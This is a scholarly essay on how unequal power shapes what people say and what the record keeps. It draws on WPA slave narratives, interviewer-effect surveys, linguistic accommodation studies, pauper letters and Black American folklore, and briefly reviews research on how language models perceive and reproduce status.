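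Roscoe Lewis, who ran the Negro Writers' Unit in Virginia, recorded a story from Henrietta King that the state director, Eudora Ramsay Richardson, did not believe. King said that when she was eight or nine she took some candy, and her mistress held her head under a rocking chair while whipping her. The chair crushed her jaw and disfigured her for life. Richardson went to see King, who told her the same story almost word for word, and whose face was as Lewis had described it. Richardson still thought Lewis was too credulous, and eventually had white staff check everything the Black interviewers produced.

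The former slave, the interviewer or an editor could therefore have made a master seem kind in the finished text. Signs of an unkind master might also have escaped the notice of all three. James Bolton told a white interviewer in Georgia that his master never allowed an overseer to whip anyone, but added that the master did all the whipping himself and "sho' could burn 'em up with that lash". Stewart thinks that Bolton hid the fact of the whippings in what sounded like praise, which seems right because Bolton does mention the lash.

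Stewart's reading of Josephine Anderson's interview is more doubtful. Anderson told a white interviewer in Florida about a ghost, a silent white man who walked beside her along the railway until she asked him to leave because of what people might say. Stewart takes this as a comment on the interviewer's unwelcome presence. It may have been, but Anderson would have told the story the same way if she simply believed she had met a ghost.

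### Two accounts from Henrietta Street

The South Carolina volume of the Federal Writers' Project's *Slave Narratives* (1941) contains three pieces about one woman, who lived at 17 Henrietta Street in Charleston and said she was over a hundred. Jessie A. Butler wrote two and called her Susan Hamlin. Augustus Ladson wrote the other and called her Susan Hamilton. Butler appears in one of her own pieces as a white "friend". The volume does not give Ladson's race, but History Matters, a website for history teachers, identifies Butler as white and the other interviewer as African American.

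When Butler visited on 6 July, Hamlin assumed she came from the welfare office, which had helped Hamlin until it closed. Butler did not correct her. Butler also asked leading questions. When Hamlin mentioned that her owner, a banker named Edward Fuller, had hired her out to look after children and kept the seven dollars a month she earned, Butler asked whether that wasn't fair, since he fed and clothed her. Hamlin agreed that it was.

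Hamlin told Ladson about many of the same subjects.

| Subject | What she told Butler | What she told Ladson |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller's household | Fuller was a good Christian man, and the Black children screamed with grief when he died | The laundress, Clory, threw her pregnant mistress out of the laundry and got the worst beating Hamlin ever saw |
| Sales | Some owners sold babies, usually while the mother was out, but Fuller sold nobody | People screamed night and day as owners sold their relatives, and one owner sold a bride the morning after her wedding |
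| Childbirth | Owners looked after new mothers because people have to be strong to work | Women gave birth at about eight in the morning and had to be back at work by twelve |
| White people | God prospered them and sent them to teach Africans religion, by bondage if necessary | They were "so brazen": they drove the Indians off their land, failed to enslave them, and went to Africa instead |

Ladson's version, unlike Butler's, also includes her account of her father, who belonged to a cruel man on Edisto Island. After being whipped, he took his master into the woods, tied him to a tree, gave him the same number of lashes and escaped to New York.

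The most striking difference is in the last row of the table. Hamlin explained in both conversations how white people had come to dominate Indians and Africans, but she gave the story opposite morals. Forgetfulness could explain why Clory is missing from one interview, but it could hardly explain why the moral changed.

Hamlin qualified her praise of slavery. When Butler asked whether most masters were kind, Hamlin said that some were kind and some were mean, and that "heaps of wickedness" went on. She described mothers screaming when their babies were sold. She did not extend this criticism to her own owner, so a white visitor could accept it without much discomfort.

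The accounts also agree on a good deal. In both, Fuller hired her out for seven dollars a month and took the household to Aiken during the war. She told Ladson that Fuller never wanted to sell his slaves, which is close to what she told Butler. She also told both of them that she still went to look at the old house on St Philip Street. These points are more credible because she repeated them to different interviewers, and her visits to the house suggest she felt some attachment to it.

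Both interviewers may have influenced Hamlin's answers, so Ladson's version cannot simply be treated as the truth and Butler's as the mask. Butler printed her questions, which show how she led Hamlin, while Ladson printed only the answers. Hamlin complained to Butler about a man from the government who had come a month earlier, asked her "didn't de white people do dis", and paid her a dime. If that was Ladson, he may have asked leading questions too. But Hamlin might equally have been trying to keep Butler, who was white, from blaming her for what she had told him. Ladson's version is also not always accurate. In it, Hamlin wrongly says that Lincoln's assassin shot him during a handshake, and gives this as her reason for no longer shaking hands.

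Butler believed that Hamlin never suspected what she wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which shows that Hamlin already knew people were going around asking about slavery. Butler may also have had Ladson's work in mind. His version uses the names Hamilton and Collins, and Butler insisted in her notes that the name was "Hamlin not Hamilton" and, before marriage, "Calder not Collins".

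The same woman gave both interviews, so differences between respondents can't explain why her accounts differed. The interviewers, however, differed in more than race. Besides being white, Butler was a woman, asked different questions and seemed to have welfare money to give out. Separating the effects of these differences requires many more interviews.

### Escott's count

Paul Escott classified the interviews by hand for *Slavery Remembered* (1979), using eighty-one variables such as occupation and attitude to the master. Unfavourable attitudes to former masters were expressed by 26 per cent of the people who spoke to white interviewers, compared with 39 per cent of those who spoke to Black interviewers. The gap over food was larger. Among people who rated their food, 72 per cent of those who spoke to white interviewers called it good, compared with 46 per cent of those who spoke to Black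 interviewers.

White people conducted about four fifths of the interviews for which Kambhampati could establish the interviewer's race. Averaged in that proportion, Escott's percentages would come to about 29 per cent unfavourable, so a reader who ignored the interviewer would get a figure much nearer to what people told white interviewers. As in the invented village, collecting more interviews in the same proportion would not correct this.

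In the 1990s, local members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans made this mistake while teaching a community college course in North Carolina. They contended, on the basis of these interviews, that 70 per cent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. Escott's figure for white interviewers would give 74 per cent if everyone who did not complain were counted as satisfied. The historian John Blassingame left the interviews out of *The Slave Community* (1972) because he feared they would lead to this picture of the plantation.

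Even among people who spoke to Black interviewers, 61 per cent made no criticism of their masters that Escott counted. Some may have had decent masters, some may have been too young to have had much contact with them, and some may have remained cautious.

Escott did not test whether the differences he found could have arisen by chance. His data also included earlier interviews by staff of Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two projects worked.

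### Counting words by computer

Kambhampati repeated the comparison by computer on 1,463 interviews, 286 by Black interviewers and 1,177 by white ones. Half of the interviews came from Arkansas, so the thesis also reports that state's results separately. The table shows how often certain words appeared in an average interview.

| Words | All states, white interviewer | All states, Black interviewer | Arkansas, white interviewer | Arkansas, Black interviewer |
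|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whips, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 2.46 |
| Beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Patrollers | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Ku Klux Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Patrollers were members of the white patrols that policed slaves. Every difference in the table except the one for "happy" was too large to be easily explained by chance. However, Kambhampati warns that the significance tests are only illustrative, because the interviews were not a random sample.

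The two averages for mentions of whipping to Black interviewers cannot both be right. An average of 2.46 over the 161 Arkansas interviews implies 396 mentions, but an average of 1.15 over all 286 interviews, including those from Arkansas, implies only 330. If the average for all states is correct, the Arkansas average can be at most 2.05. If the Arkansas average is correct, the average for all states must be at least 1.38. Either way, former slaves mentioned whipping much more often to Black interviewers.

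Kambhampati describes the averages as adjusted for length, but they appear to be unadjusted, because multiplying each one by its number of interviews gives a whole number. This matters because Black interviewers' texts were 38 per cent longer, at about 1,020 words against 741. Per thousand words, people mentioned whipping about twice as often to Black interviewers, not nearly three times. For "beat" and "hurt", the ratio falls from 1.6 to about 1.2. The texts may be longer because people spoke more candidly to Black interviewers, or because those interviewers wrote more down.

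The thesis also used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group in the Arkansas interviews included "whip", "patroller" and "run". It accounted for 19 per cent of the average interview by a Black interviewer and 12 per cent of the average one by a white interviewer. Another group, which included "vote" and "farm", seemed to concern life after slavery. It accounted for 4 per cent of the average interview by a Black interviewer and 19 per cent of the average one by a white interviewer. Kambhampati suggests that people may have talked about later life to avoid talking about slavery. Another possible explanation is that white interviewers asked about later life more.

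A program could predict the interviewer's race correctly in 92 per cent of the Arkansas interviews from their mixture of topics alone. Always guessing "white" would have been correct in 78 per cent, because white people conducted that share of the interviews. Some of the topics also consisted mainly of numbers or dialect spellings, so the program's predictions may have reflected how interviewers wrote rather than what former slaves said.

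### Why the sentiment test found nothing

Kambhampati also tried to measure directly how former slaves felt about their masters. The program took every sentence containing the word "master", looked up its other words in SentiWordNet, a list that scores words from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, and added up the scores. In Arkansas the average was 0.086 when the interviewer was white and 0.060 when the interviewer was Black. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the gap was even smaller in the full set.

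The word list was a poor fit for the interviews. It gave "master" a strongly positive score of 0.625, perhaps because people today talk about mastering a subject. Kambhampati had to remove the word. "Free" counted as negative. In Arkansas, "have" contributed more to the negative total than any other word. The method also ignored negation, so "not happy" scored as positive. Another list Kambhampati tried had no score for "whip".

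The failed test is therefore no evidence that people felt, or said they felt, the same with both kinds of interviewer. Escott found a difference on almost the same question by reading the interviews. The failure is a reason to be cautious about automated measures of attitude, since a word list based on modern usage can misread people for whom "master" and "free" had quite different meanings.

### Other explanations for the gap

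The project did not assign interviewers at random, and their race varied widely by state. In Kambhampati's data, Black interviewers conducted 46 interviews in Florida and white interviewers conducted 4. The corresponding counts were 5 and 239 in South Carolina, and 0 and 177 in North Carolina. Differences in testimony that seem to come from the interviewer's race could therefore come from the state instead. Kambhampati responds that the Arkansas results match those for all states, and that Arkansas is fairly representative because former slaves from all over the South had moved there.

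Arkansas supplies so much of the full set that subtracting it, using the counts implied by the thesis's averages, changes the result. In the other states combined, "beat" and "hurt" appeared 0.69 times per interview with white interviewers and 0.62 times with Black ones. Patrollers came up at nearly the same rate, 0.26 times with white interviewers and 0.30 with Black ones. The Klan came up more often with white interviewers, 0.25 times against 0.10. The whipping figures can't be recalculated this way because of the error in them.

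The word counts support the claim only in Arkansas, but they do not show that people in other states spoke freely to white interviewers. Outside Arkansas, most of the Black interviewers in the data worked in Florida and Georgia, and most of the white ones in the Carolinas and Georgia, so the comparison is largely between different places. Georgia, with 38 interviews by Black interviewers and 123 by white ones, would allow a fairer test than the other states combined.

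If a few Black interviewers in Arkansas asked everybody about whipping and the Klan, their questions could account for much of the gap without any difference in candour. A good test would compare individual interviewers and the questions they asked.

The written interviews may also differ from what the former slaves said. The Library of Congress' *A Note on the Language of the Narratives* points out that the interviewers were writers without training in transcribing speech. A white interviewer who heard about a whipping could leave it out, and so could an editor, which would make the former slaves seem more deferential in the archive than they were. To judge whether the speakers were wearing a mask, a reader needs to know whether they held something back themselves or an interviewer or editor removed it.

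Memory is a weaker explanation for the gap between what Black and white interviewers recorded. Old people may remember childhood fondly, especially if they were fed then and are hungry now, but they would do so whoever was asking. Faulty memory could produce the gap only if Black and white interviewers had visited people of different ages or with different experiences, which is possible given how casually the project chose people.

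The subject of the conversation matters too. Herman Lantz studied the interviews' accounts of family and found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected the overall reporting of family relationships. This is what we would expect if former slaves were being cautious, since they could talk about their brothers and sisters without accusing anyone white. Historians can therefore use the same interview with more confidence for some purposes than for others.

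Some former slaves spoke plainly even to white interviewers. Wilson (2022), in *I ain’ mad now and I know taint no use to lie*, describes Henrietta Butler, who in 1940 told a white interviewer in Louisiana about her owner's physical and sexual violence. Margrett Nickerson, speaking to a Black woman in Florida, described beatings that had left her unable to walk straight. She said she had prayed the malice out of her heart and would tell no lies for her former owner or about him. Wilson argues that such women had to think about their anger as well as the facts, because white society punished Black people for showing anger. Nickerson seems to have felt able to describe the violence only once she was no longer angry about it. If so, speaking to another Black woman did not remove every constraint on what she could say.

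### Experiments that varied the interviewer

Survey researchers can avoid many of these problems by having different interviewers ask similar groups of people the same questions. In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) did this with Black residents of Memphis, Tennessee. Herbert Hyman and his colleagues discussed the results in *Interviewing in Social Research* (1954).

| Answer | To Black interviewers | To white interviewers |
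|---|---|---|
| Japanese conquerors would treat Black Americans worse | 25% | 45% |
| Japanese conquerors would treat Black Americans better | 9% | 2% |
| Beating the Axis matters more than making democracy work at home | 39% | 62% |

During the war, a Black Southerner took a risk by telling a white stranger that Japanese rule might be no worse. Few people said it would be better, even to Black interviewers. The gap on the first question arose mostly because more people told Black interviewers that it would be the same, or gave them no opinion. Only the white interviewers' results suggested that most Black people in Memphis put the war ahead of democracy at home.

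A similar gap appeared a generation later in the North. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse (1971) analysed a survey of Black residents of Detroit in 1968, the year after a major riot. Interviewers asked respondents whether they could trust most white people, some or none. Of those with a white interviewer, 35 per cent answered "most", compared with 7 per cent of those with a Black interviewer. The interviewer's race made much less difference to reports of discrimination or poor living conditions. People were apparently more willing to tell a white interviewer that they had been badly treated than that they distrusted whites.

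These experiments show that the interviewer affects the answer, but not that power is the reason. Shirley Hatchett and Schuman (1975) found that white respondents in Detroit gave more liberal answers on race to Black interviewers than to white ones. These respondents had little to fear from the Black women interviewing them, and were probably being polite or trying not to look prejudiced. Some of what Black respondents told white interviewers may also have been politeness.

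If Black respondents answered white interviewers differently out of fear rather than politeness, the difference should be larger where candour is more dangerous. NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), an earlier report of Hyman's research, compared the answers of Black respondents in Memphis and New York City. The interviewer's race generally mattered less in New York, where a Black person had less to lose by offending a white one. This fits fear better than politeness, although the cities differed in many other ways, perhaps including how polite people were expected to be.

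Black interviewers do not always get the truth either. Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson (1988) compared Black respondents' answers in national election surveys with official voting records and found that nonvoters were more likely to claim they had voted if the interviewer was Black. A Black interviewer may have made them feel that they had let the group down. Scott noticed the same kind of pressure in the slave quarters.

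Former slaves' testimony cannot be checked against anything like a voting record, except where there was visible evidence such as Henrietta King's jaw. The case for an interviewer effect therefore rests on the sharp contrast between Susan Hamlin's two accounts of slavery, and on Escott's percentages, the Arkansas word counts and the later experiments. These have different weaknesses, but all suggest that what people said depended on who was interviewing them.

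Even a Black interviewer was a government employee and a stranger taking notes. The difference between what former slaves told Black and white interviewers may therefore be smaller than the difference between what they told white Southerners and what they said at home.

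## How deference shows in recorded conversation

Susan Hamlin's two interviews about slavery are unusual because a reader can compare them. Most conversations survive in one version at best, so nobody knows what the speaker would have told someone else. But if people regularly word things differently when they talk to someone with power over them, a reader might detect caution in a single transcript and allow for it. Linguists and computer scientists have looked for such differences in courtrooms, online discussions, office email and interviews with teenagers.

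### Speaking to suit the listener

Communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s, holds that people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. They converge on that person's accent, speed or choice of words to win approval or be understood, and diverge to keep their distance. People who depend on someone's goodwill have more to gain from converging, so a tenant should usually move further towards his landlord's way of talking than the landlord moves towards his. Gregory and Webster (1996) found a similar pattern in the American talk-show host Larry King, who matched his vocal pitch more closely to high-status guests, such as President Clinton, than to low-status ones.

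The linguist William Labov argued that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech. Allan Bell, in *Language style as audience design* (1984), replied that they are mainly responding to their audience. He re-examined an experiment that supporters of Labov's view relied on, in which noise played through headphones stopped people from hearing themselves. One speaker used the standard pronunciation of "th" in words like "think" much less often when he turned away from the interviewer. Without the noise, the rate fell from 96 to 72 per cent. The noise had no consistent effect on this sound, but it mattered more than the interviewer for "th" in words like "them", and one speaker is too few to settle the question. Bell's recordings of New Zealand radio are better evidence. Newsreaders who worked for two stations in the same studios changed their style with the station,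 several times a day, and it's hard to see why they would have paid more attention to one bulletin than to another.

In Bell's theory of audience design, the person addressed has the most influence on how a speaker talks, but people who are merely present or within earshot have a smaller, regular effect. Two tenants who grumble while the landlord's clerk stands nearby are therefore not quite offstage. If the transcript names only the tenants, a reader would not know why they were being careful.

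### Echoes of power

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for accommodation on a much larger scale. They used 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 between lawyers and justices of the US Supreme Court, each made up of one turn and the reply to it. They counted only function words, in eight classes: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers. People seldom notice themselves copying such words, so they are unlikely to do it for show.

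Their measure, coordination, is the chance that a reply contains a class of function words given that the previous turn did, minus the overall chance that a reply contains it:

coordination = P(reply contains the class | previous turn contained it) − P(reply contains the class)

Suppose a justice speaks to a lawyer 100 times and uses a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", in 50 of those turns. The lawyer uses a quantifier in 30 of the 50 replies to those turns, or 60 per cent, and in 15 of the other 50 replies, which makes 45 per cent overall. The lawyer's coordination is the first rate minus the overall rate, or 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A general habit of using quantifiers doesn't count as coordination, because it raises both rates.

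In the Supreme Court, lawyers coordinated more with justices than justices did with lawyers, and more with the Chief Justice than with the other justices. They also coordinated more with the justices who later voted against them, whom they most needed to persuade. Those justices coordinated less with the lawyers than supportive justices did.

The Wikipedia results only partly fit the theory. Wikipedia's administrators, or admins, can delete pages and block other editors, and the community elects them publicly. Editors coordinated more with admins than with ordinary editors, as predicted. But admins also coordinated more with other people than ordinary editors did, the opposite of the prediction. This seems to be because people who coordinate more with others are more likely to be elected. Future admins coordinated more than ordinary editors before they had any power, and winners coordinated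 more than losers during the elections.

Once elected, the winners coordinated less, and other editors coordinated more with them. The biggest change came in the second month. Candidates who lost coordinated more afterwards. This comparison of the same people before and after an election is the most convincing evidence in *Echoes of Power*, because their personalities presumably changed less than their status did.

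An effect that appears across thousands of exchanges may be of little use for judging one conversation. A program that used only coordination to pick the more powerful of two people was right for 70 per cent of the court pairs and 58 per cent of the Wikipedia pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it was trained on one setting and tested on the other, it was right 55 to 57 per cent of the time. A program that used all the words was almost perfect in court, where lawyers begin with phrases like "Your Honor", but after training on the court pairs it did worse than guessing on Wikipedia.

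### Long turns and automatic echoes

A weakness of the formula is that coordination falls when the first speaker uses a class of word more often, even if the second speaker's habits stay the same. If the justice used quantifiers in 80 turns out of 100, and the lawyer still used one in 60 per cent of replies to turns that contain one and 30 per cent of replies to turns that don't, the lawyer's overall rate would rise to 54 per cent and coordination would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. Long turns are more likely to contain any given class of word, and lawyers talked more than justices did, so the justices could have scored lower partly because they were replying to longer speeches.

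Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same conversations with a different statistical model. They too found that people echoed powerful speakers more, until they added the length of the previous turn to the model. The effect of power then vanished on Wikipedia, even though they had kept only the five word classes for which it was strongest, and it reversed in the Supreme Court. They think much of this echoing is automatic, because hearing a word makes it easier to produce, and that deliberate accommodation to powerful people probably shows up elsewhere in language.

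Their analysis seriously weakens the general claim that people echo those above them. It weakens the finding about elections less, because it did not compare the same editors before and after promotion. But newly elected admins also wrote more than before, and if their messages changed in length too, that finding could have the same problem.

### One teenager and her interviewers

Dialect gives a much stronger signal than function words. John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox (1994) studied a Black teenager in East Palo Alto, California, whom they called Foxy Boston. McNair-Knox, who is Black, interviewed her in 1990 with McNair-Knox's daughter, whom Foxy knew, and two other local teenagers present. In 1991 a white graduate student whom Foxy had never met interviewed her alone. *African American Vernacular English in California* (Rickford 2015) gives the results, along with figures from 2008,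 when McNair-Knox's daughter interviewed Foxy, then 34.

| Feature | 1990, Black interviewer she knew | 1991, white stranger | 2008, Black interviewer she knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the *-s* in "she walks" | 73% | 36% | 23% |
| Leaves out "is" or "are", as in "she nice" | 70% | 40% | 35% |
| Uses "be" for habits, as in "he be working" | 241 per hour | 78 per hour | 10 per hour |

Rickford and McNair-Knox counted five features, and these three differed significantly between the first two interviews. A linguist who had only one of the recordings would have badly misjudged how Foxy talked.

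The last column shows why it is risky to infer the audience from the wording. At 34, Foxy used all three features less with an old acquaintance than she had at about 18 with a white stranger. Rickford attributes the change to age, since adults often use less dialect than teenagers. A reader of the 2008 transcript without a label might reasonably guess that Foxy was being guarded.

The first two interviews differed in the interviewer's race, how well Foxy knew her, and who else was there. Alim (2005) separated some of these influences in *'You Know My Steez'*. Four Black teenagers each talked with eight Stanford students, all strangers, who varied in race, gender and knowledge of hip hop. The teenagers left out "is" or "are" 37 per cent of the time with the Black students and 11 per cent with the white ones, compared with 80 per cent among their own friends. Race had the largest effect, and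 the listener's gender affected only the two boys' speech. However, John Baugh's earlier study in Los Angeles, which Alim notes was of adults, found that the listener made no significant difference to this feature.

A visiting student has little power over a teenager, so these shifts probably depend more on whether the listener shares the dialect than on whether the listener is dangerous. They are good evidence that people adapt to an audience, but a reader can't treat standard English as a sign of deference.

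### Hedging to the boss

Hierarchy is clearer in workplace email. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and investigators later published a large collection of its employees' messages. In *Author Commitment and Social Power*, Prabhakaran, Ganeshkumar and Rambow (2018) used the company's organisation charts to determine who outranked whom, and a program to label how firmly employees committed themselves to what they wrote. "John will submit the report" is a firm commitment, "John may submit the report" is a weak one, and "Sara says John will submit the report" attributes the claim to Sara.

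For messages of the same length, subordinates made 48 per cent more weak commitments than superiors and attributed 65 per cent more statements to other people. Superiors made more requests and asked more questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in firm commitments. The researchers checked about 500 labels by hand and found no sign that the program made more mistakes with one group than the other.

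Fear of being wrong in front of the boss could explain this pattern, but so could the ordinary work of a junior employee. He may write "I guess" because he doesn't know, and part of his job is to tell his manager what Sara says. The hedges are better evidence of who reported to whom than of fear. They don't show what the employee thought of the manager or of Enron's accounts.

A transcript also records what the more powerful person said, which can help a reader judge how risky it was for the other person to be candid. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, scored 36,738 remarks by police officers in Oakland, California, during 981 traffic stops. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, even after controlling for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence and the outcome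 of the stop. The officers had the same legal power over both groups, so rank alone does not explain the difference. A Black driver who answered politely may have had more reason to be careful than a white driver who did the same, although the study did not analyse what drivers said.

### Humble servants

People who wrote to ask for something often showed deference far more obviously. Under the English poor law before 1834, each parish supported its own poor, including many who had moved away to find work. Those who had moved wrote home to the overseers, the parish officers who handed out relief, and some overseers kept the letters. Thomas Sokoll's *Essex Pauper Letters, 1731–1837* (2001) contains 758 of them.

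The writers commonly apologised for troubling the gentlemen, described illness, unpaid rent and hungry children, and signed themselves humble servants. Many also made a polite threat by mentioning that without help they would have to come home. They understood the overseers' budget well and knew that the parish would then have to house and feed the whole family, which usually cost more than sending a few shillings.

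These letters show what people needed and what they thought the parish owed them, but the humble phrases add little. If 95 per cent of grateful paupers and 95 per cent of resentful ones signed as humble servants, the signature is no evidence of either gratitude or resentment. It shows that the writer was asking someone who had the power to decide. Changes in the phrases are more revealing. Some people wrote to the same overseers for years, so a historian can see whether their apologies grew shorter when no money came.

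Petitions to Parliament had their own formulas, much as French requests for a royal pardon did. In 1839 the Chartists, a working-class movement, presented a petition with about 1.28 million signatures. It opened with the customary "humbly sheweth". In it they told the House of Commons "with all humility" that the present state of things must not continue, and demanded universal suffrage. The Commons voted 235 to 46 against considering it. Measuring deference by counting humble phrases would wrongly class the Chartists as meek.

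The Chartists could put a radical demand in a respectful form because they were asking openly for the vote and had more than a million people behind them. A pauper who despised the overseer had no reason to say so in a letter asking him for rent money. The two documents use similar formulas, but only the Chartists' document shows what its writers thought of their rulers.

### Language models and unequal speakers

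Language models could search many more letters and transcripts than a historian could, if they recognised unequal relationships reliably. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Shape of Power*, tested six models on 100 scenes from French and Egyptian films. They asked native speakers and models to judge, among other things, the difference in power between the characters, and scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The native speakers agreed with one another at 0.57 for French and 0.44 for Arabic. The highest agreement between a model and the native speakers was 0.35 for French and 0.23 for Arabic.

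The human scores are low too, which limits how well any model could do. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw coercion where another saw ordinary parental authority. When the models disagreed with people about coercive power, the models most often labeled it legitimate authority. A model that made this mistake with estate papers would tend to reproduce the landlord's own account of his position.

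Deference should be easier to detect in Korean, because speakers show it in their verb endings. *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants for cars, used language models to judge the politeness level of Korean sentences. The models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.69, and rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple rule that checked the endings. Agreement improved most for the deferential form. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the relationship between the speakers, since an employee who loathes his manager uses the same endings as one who admires him.

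To test whether models reproduce unequal speech when they play unequal roles, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models act out pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. Earlier research on people had found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. Four of the six models showed this pattern. With GPT-4.1, words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.3 per cent of what the lower-status character said and 1.7 per cent of what the higher-status one said. Lower-status characters also coordinated slightly more, but chance could explain the difference. Xu and colleagues doubt the evidence for such a difference in people, so it isn't clear that a realistic simulation should show it.

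*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that two copies of the same model deferred to each other unequally when researchers described one as high in status and the other as low, and almost equally when they described both as equals. Between two different models, this imbalance largely disappeared when the labels contradicted the models' abilities, and both deferred often. These simulations may show what models have learned about rank, but they are poor evidence of how a real teacher talks to a principal.

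Language models also echo the people who use them. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared conversations in eight languages and found that models converged on their users' wording more than people converge on one another's. People accommodated models about as much as they accommodate other people. By the reasoning of *Echoes of Power*, this would make the model the subordinate. But a model predicts text from the words before it, so it may repeat them without fearing anyone or withholding an opinion. Heavy echoing therefore does not by itself indicate a hidden transcript.

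### What a perfect detector could correct

Better detectors could still work only on the remarks that survived. In the invented village, a perfect detector would separate the 60 written remarks that tenants made in front of the landlord from the seven they made among themselves, and a historian could then give the seven more weight.

That correction relies entirely on the seven remarks. If they had been lost, the detector would still correctly label the other 60 as deferential. The reader would know that the tenants were talking to someone with power over them, but not whether 8 or 80 per cent of what they said in his absence was critical.

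## Folklore, oral culture and languages without written records

In the invented village, one in a hundred of the tenants' private remarks survived in writing. The share of real conversation that survives is much smaller. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated, from recordings of 396 students in the United States and Mexico, that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At that rate eight billion people would produce 128 trillion words daily. Qwen3, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion words and fragments of words, equivalent to less than seven hours of the world's talk. Students may talk more than other people, and most talk is not about landlords, but nearly all offstage speech is still lost. Much of what remains was written down because people had disguised it well enough to repeat it in front of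 outsiders, or because a collector asked for it.

### Tales, songs and rumours

*Gaming Brer Rabbit* (Peterson and Gürel, 2017) uses the best-known Brer Rabbit story to show how a slave could talk about power without mentioning a master. Brer Rabbit meets a doll made of tar on the road, greets it and gets no answer. He loses his temper, hits it and gets stuck. When Brer Fox comes to eat him, the rabbit begs him to do anything except throw him into the briar patch. The fox wants to hurt him as much as possible, so he throws him in, and the rabbit escapes.

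Peterson and Gürel read the first half of the Tar-Baby story as a warning that anyone who openly demands respect will get stuck. It could equally be a joke about white people. In the version that the Georgia journalist Joel Chandler Harris published, the rabbit orders the doll to take off its hat and say howdy, which is what many white Southerners expected of a Black man they met on the road. A teller could have made either point by tone of voice, which print does not preserve. In the second half, which is easier to interpret, the fox believes what a frightened inferior tells him, much as a historian might take a humble petition literally.

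Tricksters in Black American folktales are often cruel and amoral, and Lawrence Levine (1977) did not make heroes of them in *Black Culture and Black Consciousness*, a history of Black American songs, tales and jokes. He thought their behavior was realistic because the slaves who told the stories lived in an irrational world. He also found tricksters' tactics in plantation records. Trudier Harris, in *The Trickster in African American Literature*, quotes his list, which includes slaves who feigned illness and put rocks in their cotton baskets to make up the weight. Some masters used mules instead of horses because mules could better survive the slaves' treatment.

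Some scholars doubt that the tellers meant to comment on slavery, because the plots are often older than the plantations. The tar doll, for example, resembles a sticky figure in an Asante story from Ghana about Anansi, a trickster spider. But tellers chose which stories to keep and changed them. Zobel Marshall (2018), in *Nothing but Pleasant Memories of the Discipline of Slavery*, points out that the Asante Anansi had many dealings with the gods, who hardly appear in the Jamaican stories. In Jamaica, Anansi dodges the whip and steals the master's sheep. These changes are good evidence of what Jamaican slaves thought, though the inherited plots reveal little about it.

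Levine's account of folklore after emancipation also supports the political reading. The manipulative trickster increasingly gave way to heroes who confronted white power directly, including the boxer Joe Louis. Tellers apparently disguised their meaning less once they were no longer enslaved. Levine also connected the change to growing individualism, so reduced danger may not be the full explanation.

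Songs could have two meanings. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1855 that when he and his friends sang about reaching Canaan, they meant the North. He had earlier written that he was astonished to meet Northerners who thought slaves sang because they were contented. His explanation is valuable because singers rarely left one, and without it a reader would see only the hymn's religious meaning.

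Jokes needed less disguise among friends. In one old joke, Black people in a Southern town had to put their heads in a barrel when they felt like laughing. The folklorist Alan Dundes took the title of a 1973 collection from this joke.

Rumour protects the people who spread it, because they can say that somebody else started it. In 1823 slaves in Demerara, a British colony in what is now Guyana, heard that the king had freed them and that the colonists were hiding the news. The British government had only recommended milder treatment. Thousands rose in revolt, and the trials that followed recorded the rumour. It shows what people hoped for, but not necessarily that they trusted the king, since rebels had a better defence if they claimed to be obeying him.

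### What collectors heard and printed

By 1900 about forty Anansi stories from Jamaica were in print in English. Most of the main collectors were white middle-class women, who complained that people would not talk to them. Una Jeffery-Smith reported in 1899 that nurses, when asked for a story, would promptly answer "don't know none". She thought they were ashamed of their dialect. Zobel Marshall suggests that the shame may have been a trickster's pose, because the stories described ways of getting around an employer. In Louisiana, Alcée Fortier, who believed that slaves had been contented, thought it strange that old Black people disliked telling him the tales they had once told to entertain their little masters.

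Zora Neale Hurston, a Black Southerner who collected folklore in the 1930s, explained in *Mules and Men* that Black Southerners seldom refused a white questioner outright. They told him enough to satisfy him and kept the rest to themselves: "He can read my writing but he sho' can't read my mind." Zurawski's *Feel Beauty Supply, post 11*, in Jacket2, argues that Hurston treated her academic readers the same way, and cites the finding that white readers took the book as harmless and funny. Hurston also had to manage a rich white patron, whose contract made Hurston an employee and required her to get permission to use her own material.

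Besides animal stories, slaves told stories about John, a slave who gets the better of Old Master almost every time. The John stories showed the conflict between slave and master openly, which may explain why collectors first printed mostly animal stories and noticed the John stories later. Trudier Harris reports the general belief that tellers had kept these from prying researchers. Demand for animal stories probably mattered too, since collectors who asked for them would get more of them. Joel Chandler Harris's first book of rabbit stories sold out its 3,000 copies within two weeks in 1880, and by 1883 he was short of material and writing to another collector, Charles Colcock Jones Jr.

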